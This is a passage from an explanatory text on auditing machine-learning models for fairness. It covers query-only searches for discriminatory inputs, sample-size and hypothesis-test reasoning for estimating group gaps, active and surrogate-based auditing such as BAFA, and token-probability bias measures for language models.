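MAFT found more inputs than the two white-box methods and was slower than EIDIG, but neither difference was statistically significant. Its small lead over EIDIG therefore does not mean that estimated gradients work better than real ones. AEQUITAS did far worse, partly because it kept returning to inputs it had already tried. It also started from random inputs, whereas MAFT started from training data, so the gap may not be due entirely to the estimated gradient. Symbolic Generation was too slow for the main comparison. In a smaller trial, MAFT found almost four times as many inputs and generated them more than 30 times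 as fast.

To check the gradients directly, the researchers compared MAFT's estimates with EIDIG's true gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was above 0.8 on most benchmarks, with most individual values close to 1. The search directions and feature probabilities derived from the gradients matched about as well. (For comparison, the estimate with $h=1$ in the loan example has a similarity of 0.99.)

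This is good evidence that, on small networks with unlimited queries and precise scores, a search works almost as well without gradients. The score-based search by Quan and colleagues also supports this, since it found more discriminatory inputs than EIDIG on repaired networks.

### The price of a gradient

Estimating one feature at a time is slow, so Wang and colleagues also wrote a batched version that puts all the altered records in one table and sends them through the network together. The computing time then depends much less on the number of features, but batching doesn't reduce the number of records. With $n$ features there are $n$ altered records and one original, so an interface that charges by the record will count $n+1$ queries.

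For the 137-feature medical dataset, one gradient takes 138 queries. MAFT needs the gradient at both members of a pair, so each round takes 276. The global phase allows ten rounds per seed, or up to 2,760 queries for one seed and 2.76 million for 1,000 seeds. Most seeds that lead to a pair do so in fewer than five rounds, so the actual total would be lower. At a hypothetical price of one cent per record, the maximum would cost $27,600.

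The local phase can require even more queries. It updates the gradients at most once every five attempts, or up to 200 times in the 1,000 attempts around each starting pair. Estimating those gradients can take up to 55,200 queries per starting pair. An auditor who has the weights needs none of these queries, because one backward pass computes a network's gradient, whatever the number of features.

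Random testing may take fewer queries for an auditor who needs only a few pairs. For sex in the census data, where about 3 random inputs in 100 are discriminatory, it finds a pair about every 65 queries. If MAFT's global phase succeeded on a third of its seeds, as ADF's did, it would fail on two seeds for every success. On a census model with 12 features, each failed seed would use ten rounds of 26 queries, so about 520 queries would be wasted for each success.

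This comparison is rough because it combines results from different networks. It suggests that an outside auditor should start with random inputs and turn to estimated gradients only if those find too little. A guided search should do better where pairs are much rarer than 3 in 100, although its own success rate would probably fall there too. Guided search also suits developers who want thousands of examples for retraining, but they have the weights and don't need to estimate gradients.

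### Rounded scores and missing scores

Many interfaces round their scores. With $d$ decimal places, each score can be off by half a unit in the last place, so the difference between two scores can be off by $10^{-d}$. The error this adds to the estimated gradient can therefore be as large as

$$\frac{10^{-d}}{h}$$

A smaller step reduces the approximation error but magnifies the rounding error. When scores are rounded to two decimals and $h=0.01$, rounding can shift each entry of the estimated gradient by as much as 1, while the true entries in the loan example are 0.071 and $-0.107$. All three scores needed for the estimate round to 0.23, so the estimated gradient is zero. With $h=1$, the rounded scores are 0.23, 0.31 and 0.14, and the estimate is $(0.08, -0.09)$, which is good enough to guide the search.

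Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They tried 12 step sizes from $10^{-10}$ to 10. MAFT did worse than ADF at $10^{-6}$ and below. Its results were better and stable from $10^{-5}$ to 10, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded at 10. They recommend a step of 1, the smallest change possible in their coded data. This also suits a real loan form, which would not accept a fractional number of debts, such as 4.01. At the edge of a feature's range, MAFT can produce a value that isn't permitted, because it adds the step without checking the result. A laboratory network will still score such a record, but a form may reject it, and the auditor would have to subtract the step instead.

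Rounding does the most damage far from the decision boundary, where the search most needs a gradient to follow. A woman with three years in her job and 12 debts scores 0.0025. Another year would raise that to 0.0037, and another debt would lower it to 0.0014. All three scores round to 0.00, so the estimated gradient is zero in both features, and the global phase leaves the record unchanged. A larger step might avoid this, but it would also make the estimate less accurate near the boundary.

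If the interface returns no score, Wang and colleagues suggest using 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the other, which they call simple but coarse. This in effect rounds every score to 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero unless a one-unit change reverses the decision. For the woman with three years and four debts, a one-unit change to either feature leaves the decision the same. The global phase would do little more than test its seeds, and the local phase would have no basis for choosing one feature over another. MAFT's results therefore provide very little evidence about how it would perform with label-only access.

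### Borrowing gradients from a surrogate

With labels alone, an auditor can train a surrogate to imitate the bank's model and take gradients from the surrogate. Because the auditor owns the surrogate, they can compute as many gradients as they need without querying the bank's model. (Surrogates can also be used to estimate group gaps, where their mistakes matter more.) Jiang, Shen and colleagues developed this approach into a method called BREAM in *Black-Box Fairness Testing with Shadow Models*. BREAM needs only the model's decisions and the permitted range of each feature, not the training data from which MAFT takes its seeds.

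BREAM works in four steps:

1. It submits 500 random inputs and records the decisions.
2. It trains a small network on these answers, uses the network's gradients to create more inputs, gets decisions for those too, and retrains.
3. It runs a two-phase search like ADF's with the surrogate's gradients. It queries the real model only to check whether an input is discriminatory.
4. Each time the number of labelled inputs doubles, it sorts them into clusters and trains a separate surrogate for each one. It then spends more of the query budget on clusters where a larger share of inputs has been discriminatory.

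The last step helps because discrimination is concentrated in certain parts of the input space. When Jiang and colleagues divided random census inputs into four clusters, changing race altered the decision for 9.4 per cent of inputs in one cluster and 0.3 per cent in another. BREAM also stops searching a neighbourhood after 160 failed attempts.

Jiang and colleagues gave each method 50,000 queries to six-layer networks trained on the census, credit and bank data. The table shows how many discriminatory inputs each method found.

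| Data and protected attribute | AEQUITAS | Symbolic Generation | ADF (white-box) | BREAM (label-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 932 | 642 | 8,637 | 8,022 |
| Census, age | 672 | 199 | 8,860 | 9,589 |
| Census, sex | 1,362 | 70 | 16,576 | 17,357 |
| Census, race | 1,307 | 148 | 11,345 | 11,981 |
| Credit, age | 1,609 | 577 | 8,984 | 8,024 |
| Credit, sex | 1,304 | 369 | 16,653 | 15,531 |

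On average, BREAM found about ten times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS and 99 per cent as many as ADF. All the query-only methods began from random inputs, so better seeds don't explain the gap between BREAM and AEQUITAS. Symbolic Generation did badly because its explanations use so many queries. By default it queries 2,000 variations of a record for each explanation, so 50,000 queries would allow only 25 explanations. Jiang and colleagues cut the variations to twice the number of features, but the method still came last in every comparison.

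The near-tie with ADF is harder to interpret because both methods had advantages. ADF started from the real training data, while BREAM directed its queries towards promising clusters. Jiang and colleagues credit the clusters for the cases where BREAM did better. Quan and colleagues showed that the way a search divides its budget can change ADF's total by more than half. The near-tie therefore shows that a well-organised search can make up for not having the real gradients, but not that the surrogate's gradients were as accurate. The surrogate's design mattered little, as the number of inputs found varied by an average of 4.6 per cent across three designs.

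BREAM's 50,000 queries would cost $500 at one cent each, which a consumer group could probably afford. But a public loan form is unlikely to accept 50,000 applications from one person. Jiang and colleagues warn that BREAM may work less well against a provider that defends itself against model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it. Training a surrogate is a form of extraction, and the provider may not be able to tell an auditor from a competitor.

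BREAM handles only tabular data. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, note that neither BREAM nor MAFT applies directly to large language models, because the models' outputs are unstructured and depend on context. A prompt has no fixed list of features to change by one unit, and the response often contains no single decision to compare.

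### More realistic inputs at a higher price

BREAM and MAFT can generate implausible applicants, just as ADF can. LIMI, the method in *Latent Imitator*, reduces this problem with its generative model, which turns a list of random numbers, $z$, into a record of a plausible person. LIMI generates a million such records and submits them to the audited model. It keeps those with a confidence score of at least 0.7 and fits a flat boundary, $w\cdot z+b=0$, between the accepted and refused ones. If $w$ has length 1, a single step moves any list of random numbers onto this boundary:

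$$z_0 = z-(w\cdot z+b)\,w$$

For example, with $w=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $b=-1$, the point $(3, 4)$ moves to $(0.6, 0.8)$. LIMI converts the new point back into a record, changes the protected attribute and compares the decisions. Because the flat boundary only approximates the real one, LIMI also tries a nearby point on each side.

LIMI found an average of 149,711 discriminatory inputs per benchmark in an hour, 18 times as many as NeuronFair found in the same time. It also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and lack the useful gradients that ADF and EIDIG need. To measure how natural the generated records were, the researchers compared the distribution of each feature, and the correlations between features, with the original data, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. LIMI scored between 80 and 83 per cent, the white-box searches averaged about 69, and AEQUITAS and Symbolic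 Generation averaged 58 and 49. Because the score describes the whole collection, a collection with a high score can still contain some records that no real person could have.

An outside auditor would have two difficulties with LIMI. It makes a million queries before the search begins, 20 times BREAM's entire budget, and the published method uses scores to filter them. Its generative model also has to learn from records that resemble the bank's applicants, which an outsider may not have. The auditor could use public data instead, but the inputs would then be realistic for the people in that dataset and not necessarily for the bank's customers.

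The LIMI experiments also measured how often changing a protected attribute altered a model's decisions, both on the original records and on random inputs. For race in the census data, decisions changed for 16.3 per cent of the records and 7.1 per cent of the random inputs. For age, the figures were 26.9 and 10.7 per cent. The original records also had the higher rate in the credit, bank and medical data, though sometimes only slightly. A rate that THEMIS estimates from random inputs can therefore be far too low for the people a model is used on. Retraining on LIMI's inputs reduced the rate on the original records by 33 per cent on average.

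### What the comparison with gradients leaves out

MAFT and BREAM match ADF and EIDIG, but a model's internals can be used for more than following gradients. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents BoxQTE, which works on models such as random forests. It maps the entire region of the input space where changing a protected attribute changes the decision, then draws discriminatory inputs from that region. On average, it found 12 times as many of these inputs in 50 seconds as the best of four query-only searches found in an hour.

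The multiple means little, because once BoxQTE has the map it can draw as many inputs as the researchers ask for. Its result on a credit model that rarely discriminated by age is more informative. The model scored 0.9996 on the paper's fairness measure, and the best query-only search found at most 1,930 discriminatory inputs in an hour. BoxQTE found 999,987 from a million draws in 32 seconds. On a model like this, white-box access makes far more difference than the comparisons with ADF and EIDIG suggest.

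## Estimating a gap between groups from a limited number of queries

A discriminatory pair shows that a model treats one input unequally. To find out whether a bank accepts women less often than men, an auditor has to estimate two acceptance rates, and each query costs money or uses up part of an allowance. Random sampling needs only the model's decisions and works on any model. Selecting the queries instead can require far fewer of them, but it relies on assumptions about the model that an outsider often can't check.

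### How many random queries an audit needs

Suppose the auditor draws $n$ applicants at random from each group, submits them all, and finds that the bank accepts shares $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$. A share based on $n$ yes-or-no answers has a variance of about $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the 95 per cent interval for the demographic parity gap is

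$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n}}$$

If both rates are near one half, each product is about 0.25 and the margin of error is $\varepsilon = 1.96\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5}{\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{1.92}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, therefore takes about 770 queries per group, and a margin of 0.02 takes about 4,800.

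When acceptance is rare, the same margin of error takes fewer queries, but the auditor usually needs a smaller margin. If an employer shortlists 10 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, the gap is only 2 points, but the impact ratio is 0.8, the minimum under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Measuring that gap to within 2 points takes almost 1,600 applicants per group, and the interval would still run from 0 to 4 points.

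A margin of 0.05 also doesn't mean that the auditor will usually detect a gap of 0.05. If the true gap is exactly 0.05, the estimate comes out lower about half the time, and the interval then includes zero. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, start instead from the chance of detecting a gap, which statisticians call *power*. For 80 per cent power, the total number of queries is

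$$n_{\text{total}} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\tau-U)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_A^2}{s}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{1-s}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the gap the auditor wants to detect, $U$ is the gap the rules tolerate, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$ for each group, and $s$ is the share of queries that goes to group A. With $\tau=0.05$, $U=0$ and rates near one half, the auditor needs about 3,140 queries, or 1,570 per group. That is twice as many as the margin of error alone would require.

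The best split gives each group queries in proportion to its $\sigma$. If the bank accepts half of group A and a tenth of group B, five eighths of the queries should go to A. But this reduces the total number of queries only from about 2,130 to 2,010, so an equal split is nearly as good. The choice of fairness measure matters more. For equal opportunity, only applicants who would repay provide information. A similar restriction raised the required sample size by a factor of about 1.6 in Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income.

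### Small groups, intersections and shared queries

If a minority makes up 5 per cent of applicants, a random draw has to include about 15,400 people to contain 770 from the minority. An auditor who knows each person's group can submit only 770 from each, which is a form of *stratified sampling*. A small group therefore makes the records harder to collect but doesn't raise the number of queries.

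Intersecting groups raise both the number of queries and the number of comparisons. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and 770 queries for each comes to 30,800. The auditor also has 780 pairs of groups to compare. If the model is fair and the auditor tests each pair at the 5 per cent level, about 39 pairs will look unfair by chance, and the largest measured gap will typically be about 8 percentage points. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent among the 780 comparisons, which raises the multiplier in the margin of error from 1.96 to about 4.0. A margin of 0.05 then takes 3,200 queries per group, or 128,000 in total. Singh and colleagues leave open how to reduce this number by sharing information across groups.

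Auditors who test the same model for bias on different attributes can share the answers they receive. The model's decision on a married woman's application, for example, is useful for auditing both sex and marital status. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues simulated such audits on census, credit and criminal justice data, treating the recorded outcomes as the model's decisions. When two auditors cooperated, their average error fell by 17.4 to 24.6 per cent. Doubling a random sample would reduce it by 29 per cent. The gain from cooperating was smaller, probably because each auditor had split their own queries equally between two groups, while the answers from the other auditor were less balanced.

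Planning queries together can make auditors' estimates less accurate. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 combinations, and auditors who agree to divide their queries equally give each combination about 3 per cent of them. In the datasets de Vos and colleagues used, the largest combination always contains at least 10 per cent of the population, so the plan assigns too few queries to the most common combinations. On the census data, the error was higher with five auditors than with four. When auditors only shared their answers afterwards, the error kept falling as more auditors took part, but this requires each auditor to record the attributes that the others care about.

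### Who has to prove what

Whether a bank passes an audit depends on the claim the auditor starts from, as well as on the interval. Suppose the law tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, and an auditor with 770 applicants from each group measures a gap of 7, with an interval from 2 to 12. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a default claim, the *null hypothesis*, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the default is that the bank complies, the auditor has to show that the gap is above 5 points. The interval includes gaps below 5, so the bank passes. If the default is that the bank does not comply, the bank has to show that the gap is below 5 points, and it fails on the same evidence because the interval also includes gaps above 5.

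Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, because it determines who bears the burden of proof. It also affects how much data the bank wants the auditor to have. Suppose the measured gap is 2 points. The interval's upper end is 7 points with 770 applicants per group and 4 points with 4,800. A bank that has to prove compliance would want the larger sample, but if the auditor has to prove a violation, the bank gains nothing from more data and may prefer to hand over as little as possible.

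New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur read the law as requiring statistically significant audits without specifying a null hypothesis. A significant result can reject the null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that a tool complies, a tool that does comply should not produce a significant result, however much data the employer provides.

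Singh and colleagues recommend "the model is fair" as the null hypothesis for external audits, because rejecting it supports a public finding of unfairness. This is sensible for a consumer group preparing an accusation, provided that nobody takes a failure to reject as showing that the model is fair. They suggest the reverse for internal audits, where a company wants to be able to conclude that its model is fair. Hartmann and colleagues would have auditors report the interval first and declare a violation only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit. This shows the uncertainty but still gives the audited company the benefit of the doubt.

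Some tests also need information that a model's outputs don't directly provide. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) tests models that predict a number, such as an exam grade, by measuring how far the data would have to move for the model to count as fair. The general threshold for rejecting fairness depends on the model's gradient, which an outsider would have to estimate. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the gap, needs only the outputs, but it flagged fair models more often in the paper's synthetic experiments.

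### Keeping only the models that fit the answers

Random sampling ignores anything the auditor knows about how the model works. Suppose incomes in group A are spread evenly from \$20,000 to \$60,000 and incomes in group B from \$10,000 to \$50,000. The auditor knows that the bank lends to everyone above a certain income $t$, but not what $t$ is. If $t$, in thousands of dollars, is between 20 and 50, the gap is

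$$\frac{60-t}{40}-\frac{50-t}{40}=0.25$$

Outside that range the gap is smaller. The auditor submits an application with an income of \$20,000, which the bank refuses, and one with \$50,000, which it accepts. So $t$ lies between the two, and the gap is exactly 25 percentage points. Two queries are enough to determine the gap, although the auditor still doesn't know whether the threshold is \$25,000 or \$45,000.

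Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. Start with every model that the bank might be using.
2. Find the largest and smallest demographic parity gap among these models. If the two differ by no more than $2\varepsilon$, report the midpoint, which can't be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.
3. Otherwise, submit an input on which the models disagree, discard every model that gives a different answer from the bank's, and return to step 2.

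The set of models that remain is called the *version space*. To choose each input, Yan and Zhang consider the worst answer the bank could give. If $V$ is the version space and $V_{x,y}$ is what remains of it after the bank gives answer $y$ to input $x$, the number of queries still needed is

$$\text{Cost}(V) = 1+\min_x \max_y \text{Cost}(V_{x,y})$$

The auditor needs no more queries once the gaps that remain possible differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case.

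Finding the best input in this way takes too much computation, so the paper also gives a practical version. It picks a candidate model and finds a small set of inputs that would determine the gap if that candidate were correct. If the bank's answers match the candidate's on all of these inputs, the audit ends; otherwise, the method uses the mismatch to choose another candidate. The number of queries exceeds the optimum only by factors that grow with the logarithms of the numbers of possible models and inputs. The estimate also stays accurate if the bank later changes its model, as long as the new model was among the original candidates and gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

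These guarantees require only label access, but the auditor must know what type of model the bank uses and how features are distributed in each group. In the income example, the estimate can be far off if the first assumption is wrong. Suppose the bank lends to members of group A who earn more than \$30,000, but to members of group B only if they earn at least \$50,000. It gives the same answers to the auditor's two applications, so the method would still report a gap of exactly 25 points, while the true gap is 75. Random sampling would have revealed the true gap with a few hundred queries.

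Even when the assumptions hold, the saving depends on how simple the model is. Yan and Zhang show that an auditor of a linear model with $d$ features, normally distributed in each group, needs roughly $d$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 features and an error of 0.02, that means 10 queries instead of 2,500. More flexible types of model can produce many more patterns of decisions. The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can label in every possible way. If it exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$, there are models and populations for which no method does much better than random sampling. Large neural networks easily exceed this threshold, so an auditor can't count on a saving without knowing more about the network.

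### Estimating the gap without knowing the type of model

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, drop the assumption about the type of model. Their method, AFA, treats the model as a weighted sum of simple patterns, and the weights are called Fourier coefficients. Let $h$ be 1 for an acceptance and $-1$ for a refusal, and let $g$ be 1 for group A and $-1$ for group B. If the groups are equally large, the coefficient for group membership alone is

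$$\mathbb{E}[h\,g] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid A]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid B] = \tfrac12(2p_A-1)-\tfrac12(2p_B-1) = p_A-p_B$$

The auditor only needs to estimate the demographic parity gap, so it can ignore most of what the model does. For groups of unequal size, the Active Fourier Auditor (AFA) estimates the gap by solving a quadratic equation.

The auditor still has to estimate the coefficient by averaging yes-or-no answers, so AFA's guarantee for group gaps requires the number of queries to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as random sampling does. But in experiments with three datasets and three types of model, AFA had a lower average error than random sampling in all nine cases. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, AFA's error was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for random sampling. The difference was smaller for logistic regression on drug consumption data, at 0.220 compared with 0.254.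 Yan and Zhang's method could run in only one of the nine cases, where its error was 0.312.

Ajarra and colleagues used budgets of 200 to 1,000 queries in their main comparison on COMPAS, and some of the errors they report for random sampling are surprisingly large. For a yes-or-no decision, sampling 100 people from each group, which takes 200 queries, should give an average error of no more than about 0.06. AFA's advantage over a well-balanced random sample may therefore be smaller than their results suggest.

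In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor submits one person from each group at a time and sees only how the decisions differ, which limits what the auditor learns about the model. With two groups, the reply is 1 if the bank accepts only the first person, $-1$ if it accepts only the second, and 0 if it treats both alike. The average reply is the demographic parity gap, regardless of how the auditor pairs people. The auditor can also average the replies separately for different incomes to see where the gap is widest.

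Yan and Zhang suggested that future methods choose queries by how much the candidate models disagree about the gap itself. Ajarra and Basu do this and prove bounds on the number of queries. These bounds depend on the complexity of the comparisons between groups rather than that of the whole model. The approach could appeal to a bank that fears someone will copy its model, but the bank would have to build a special interface because an ordinary loan form returns each decision separately.

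### BAFA and the AUC gap

Hartmann and colleagues apply the version space to language models that return scores. Nobody can list every model that might behave like OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, so their method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditing), trains small surrogates instead:

1. It submits one text from each combination of group and true label and records the scores.
2. It trains two surrogates based on BERT, a much smaller language model. Both should reproduce every recorded score to within 0.01, but one makes the AUC gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
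3. It takes these two gaps as the ends of an interval and the midpoint as its estimate.
4. It submits the 16 texts on which the surrogates disagree most, giving extra weight to combinations of group and label that are under-represented so far, and returns to step 2.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on about 50,000 online comments from the CivilComments dataset and about 50,000 short biographies. They counted the queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below 0.02. The middle row of the table shows a version of BAFA that trains the same surrogates but doesn't choose its queries.

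| Method | Queries on comments | Queries on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Surrogates with stratified sampling | 457 | 512 |
| BAFA | 144 | 340 |

BAFA needed about a fortieth as many queries as stratified sampling on the comments and a fifth as many on the biographies. Most of the reduction came from the surrogates, which can estimate scores for the thousands of texts the auditor never submits. The fortyfold figure is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for stratified sampling on the comments runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

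The comments were an easy test. The audited model was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive language, so the surrogates had almost the same design. Hartmann and colleagues had also deliberately given it a large AUC gap of about 0.14 by corrupting its training labels. GPT-4.1-mini, which scored the biographies, had a natural gap between men and women of only 0.02 to 0.045. A gap this small makes the error targets easier to meet than they look. An auditor who reported a gap of zero without submitting any queries would have met the looser target of 0.05, for which BAFA needed 148 queries and stratified sampling needed 212.

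Hartmann and colleagues scored the biographies by asking GPT-4.1-mini to write a whole number from 0 to 100 for each of 28 occupations, adding up to 100, and used the number for "professor" rather than a token probability. An auditor who can see only the model's text could do the same, so this experiment shows that BAFA can work with label-only access if the model gives a confidence score when asked. The numbers don't have to be calibrated to estimate an AUC gap, but they are coarse, and many biographies may receive the same one. The result also describes the model's behaviour under this prompt, and an employer may use a different one.

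BAFA's interval is certain to contain the true gap only if some surrogate can imitate the audited model closely enough and training finds the most extreme surrogates. The interval contained the true gap in 95.4 per cent of rounds on the comments but only 33.3 per cent on the biographies, where a second version of BAFA reached 37 per cent. The interval missed by about 0.01 on average, which is small in absolute terms but between a fifth and a half of the gap itself. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited model differ in design.

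A real auditor can't see the estimate's error and has to decide from the interval when to stop, so an auditor of a commercial language model could stop early with a narrow interval that doesn't contain the true gap. The auditor could set aside part of the query budget for a random sample and check BAFA's estimate against it, although a small sample would reveal only large errors.

BAFA also uses a lot of computing. Hartmann and colleagues used 828 GPU hours for 196 runs, or about four hours per run. On the biographies, BAFA saved 1,408 queries, worth \$14 at one cent each. At prices like that, stratified sampling may be cheaper overall. BAFA is more useful when the provider limits the number of queries.

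### The data the auditor has to bring

All of these methods start from a pool of people or texts, which the audited model doesn't supply. The gap depends on that pool as much as on the model. In the income example, a single threshold produced a gap of 25 points because incomes in group A were \$10,000 higher. If the bank's real applicants differed by only \$4,000, the gap under the same rule would be 10 points. Singh and colleagues advise auditors who can't sample the people the model will affect to limit their findings to the population they sampled. A consumer group that uses census records can measure how the bank's model would treat the general public, but not how it treats applicants.

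The auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to, and may have to infer this, for example from names, if records don't show it. Suppose one applicant in ten belongs to a minority, and the auditor's guess is right for 90 per cent of people in each group. Among 1,000 applicants, the auditor correctly labels 90 of the 100 minority members but also labels 90 of the other 900 as minority, so only half of the people labelled as minority belong to it. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the bank's decisions, a true gap of 10 points will look like about 5. More queries would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the wrong guesses are related to the decisions, the estimate can be too high or too low. Singh and colleagues list missing and mismeasured group data among the problems that their formulas don't yet cover.

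True outcomes are even harder to obtain, because a lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan. Suppose a bank accepts half of a group, and 90 per cent of those it accepts repay. Then 45 per cent of the group get a loan and repay it, and anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent are refused but would have repaid. The share of creditworthy people who get a loan is therefore between 47 per cent ($0.45/0.95$) and 100 per cent. Further queries to the model cannot narrow this range, because they do not reveal whether the people it refused would have repaid.

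In *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025) calculate what it would cost to find out whether people a bank would refuse would repay a loan. In their model, the auditor can have the bank lend to such people. Each case has a processing cost, and each default adds a much larger loss. If the bank lends \$5,000 each to 1,000 of these people and 30 per cent repay nothing, the defaults cost it \$1.5 million.

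RS-Audit, proposed by Das and colleagues, collects outcomes only from the group it is currently studying. If the auditor instead collected outcomes for every refused applicant until each group had enough, the bank would keep making risky loans to everyone else while the auditor waited for enough members of a small minority. For a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, RS-Audit reduces the bound on the number of loans needed by a factor of ten if refusal rates are equal. In experiments on income and law school data, Das and colleagues' methods cost about 50 per cent less than simpler ones. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can do much better than RS-Audit.

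An auditor can reduce the expected losses from defaults further if it can assume that the features of repayers and defaulters follow known types of distribution and are sufficiently different. It can then estimate most of the missing information from features alone, and the losses no longer grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A bank or a regulator could run such an experiment. A consumer group can't make a bank lend, so unless someone else collects the outcomes, it can compare acceptance rates but can't test for equal opportunity.

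## Measuring bias in language models from token probabilities

Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to interview an applicant, and the model answers "Yes" to two CVs that differ only in the name. An auditor who sees only the text finds no difference, but the token probabilities may show that "Yes" was less likely for one of the applicants. This comparison takes only two queries, so it suits an auditor with a small query budget. But researchers disagree about how well such differences predict the answers users receive, and OpenAI's newest models don't appear to return probabilities.

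### From the next token to a score

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a number $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Providers that reveal the probabilities usually return their logarithms, called token log-probabilities.

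To get a score for a decision, the auditor ends the prompt with a question such as "Should we interview this applicant? Answer Yes or No" and reads the probabilities for the first token of the reply. (Variants such as "yes" are separate tokens, so a careful auditor adds their probabilities to that of "Yes".) A convenient score is the *log-odds*, here with natural logarithms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}=z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$$

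The sum over the vocabulary cancels, so the log-odds depend only on the two answers and not on how much probability goes to other tokens.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 for one CV and 0.62 for the other, with the remaining probability on "No". The log-odds are $\log(0.70/0.30)=0.85$ and $\log(0.62/0.38)=0.49$, a difference of about 0.36, so the odds of a "Yes" are 1.43 times as high for the name on the first CV.

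The effect of this difference depends on how the employer uses the model. If the software always picks the most likely token, both applicants get an interview. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the first applicant gets a "Yes" 70 times in 100 and the second 62 times. According to Singh and colleagues' sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 550 replies to each CV to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap from the text. An employer who ranks applicants by the probability of "Yes" would put the first above the second every time.

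One pair of CVs that differ only in the name can't show that the model is reacting to sex or race, because any change of name can shift the probabilities a little, even swapping one man's name for another's. The auditor therefore needs several names from each group, and has to check that the average gap between the groups is large compared with the variation within them.

### Stereotyped sentences and swapped groups

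Many bias tests for language models involve no decision at all. They compare the probability of a sentence that expresses a stereotype with that of a nearly identical sentence about another group. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are widely used collections of such tests. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, describe the usual way to score a sentence $S$:

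$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{u\in U}\log P(u \mid U_{\setminus u}, M)$$

Here $U$ is the set of words that the two sentences share, and $M$ is the set of words that differ, such as "queer" in one and "straight" in the other. The formula measures how likely each shared word is, given all the other words in the sentence. It leaves out the probability of the group's name because a rare name would otherwise lower the sentence's score. The method needs a model such as BERT, which can fill in a missing word from the text on both sides, but researchers have adapted it for models that only predict the next token.

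The model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, and 50 is ideal. This score is easy to interpret but ignores the size of the differences. A model that strongly preferred the stereotype in half of the pairs and barely preferred the alternative in the other half would still score 50. The sentences can also be unclear or nonsensical. Felkner and colleagues cite earlier research that found many such examples in collections of this kind.

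The two-CV example uses another design, in which the auditor keeps the task the same and swaps the name, pronoun or group. This is the pair test from earlier sections, with a probability in place of a decision. It is closer to real use because the auditor can choose a task that employers or banks give the model. Some researchers apply it to questions with a right answer, so they can compare the model's accuracy as well as its confidence across groups.

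### Fairness that counts confidence

*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called UCerF that combines the two. Each test sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, for example "the physician complimented the nurse on her thoroughness". The researchers ask the model whom the pronoun refers to, then swap "her" for "his" and ask again. The right answer is the nurse both times.

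The measure takes three steps. It first turns the probabilities of the $k$ possible answers into a certainty between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{k-2^{H}}{k-1}$$

$H$ is the entropy of these probabilities in bits. The quantity $2^H$, called the *perplexity*, is 1 when the model is sure of one answer and $k$ when it considers all of them equally likely. Next, each answer gets a desirability $D$, which is $c$ if the answer is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore counts as worse than a hesitant one. The fairness of a pair with versions $A$ and $B$ is

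$$U=1-\tfrac12\,|D_A-D_B|$$

and UCerF is the average of $U$ over all pairs, where 1 is perfectly fair.

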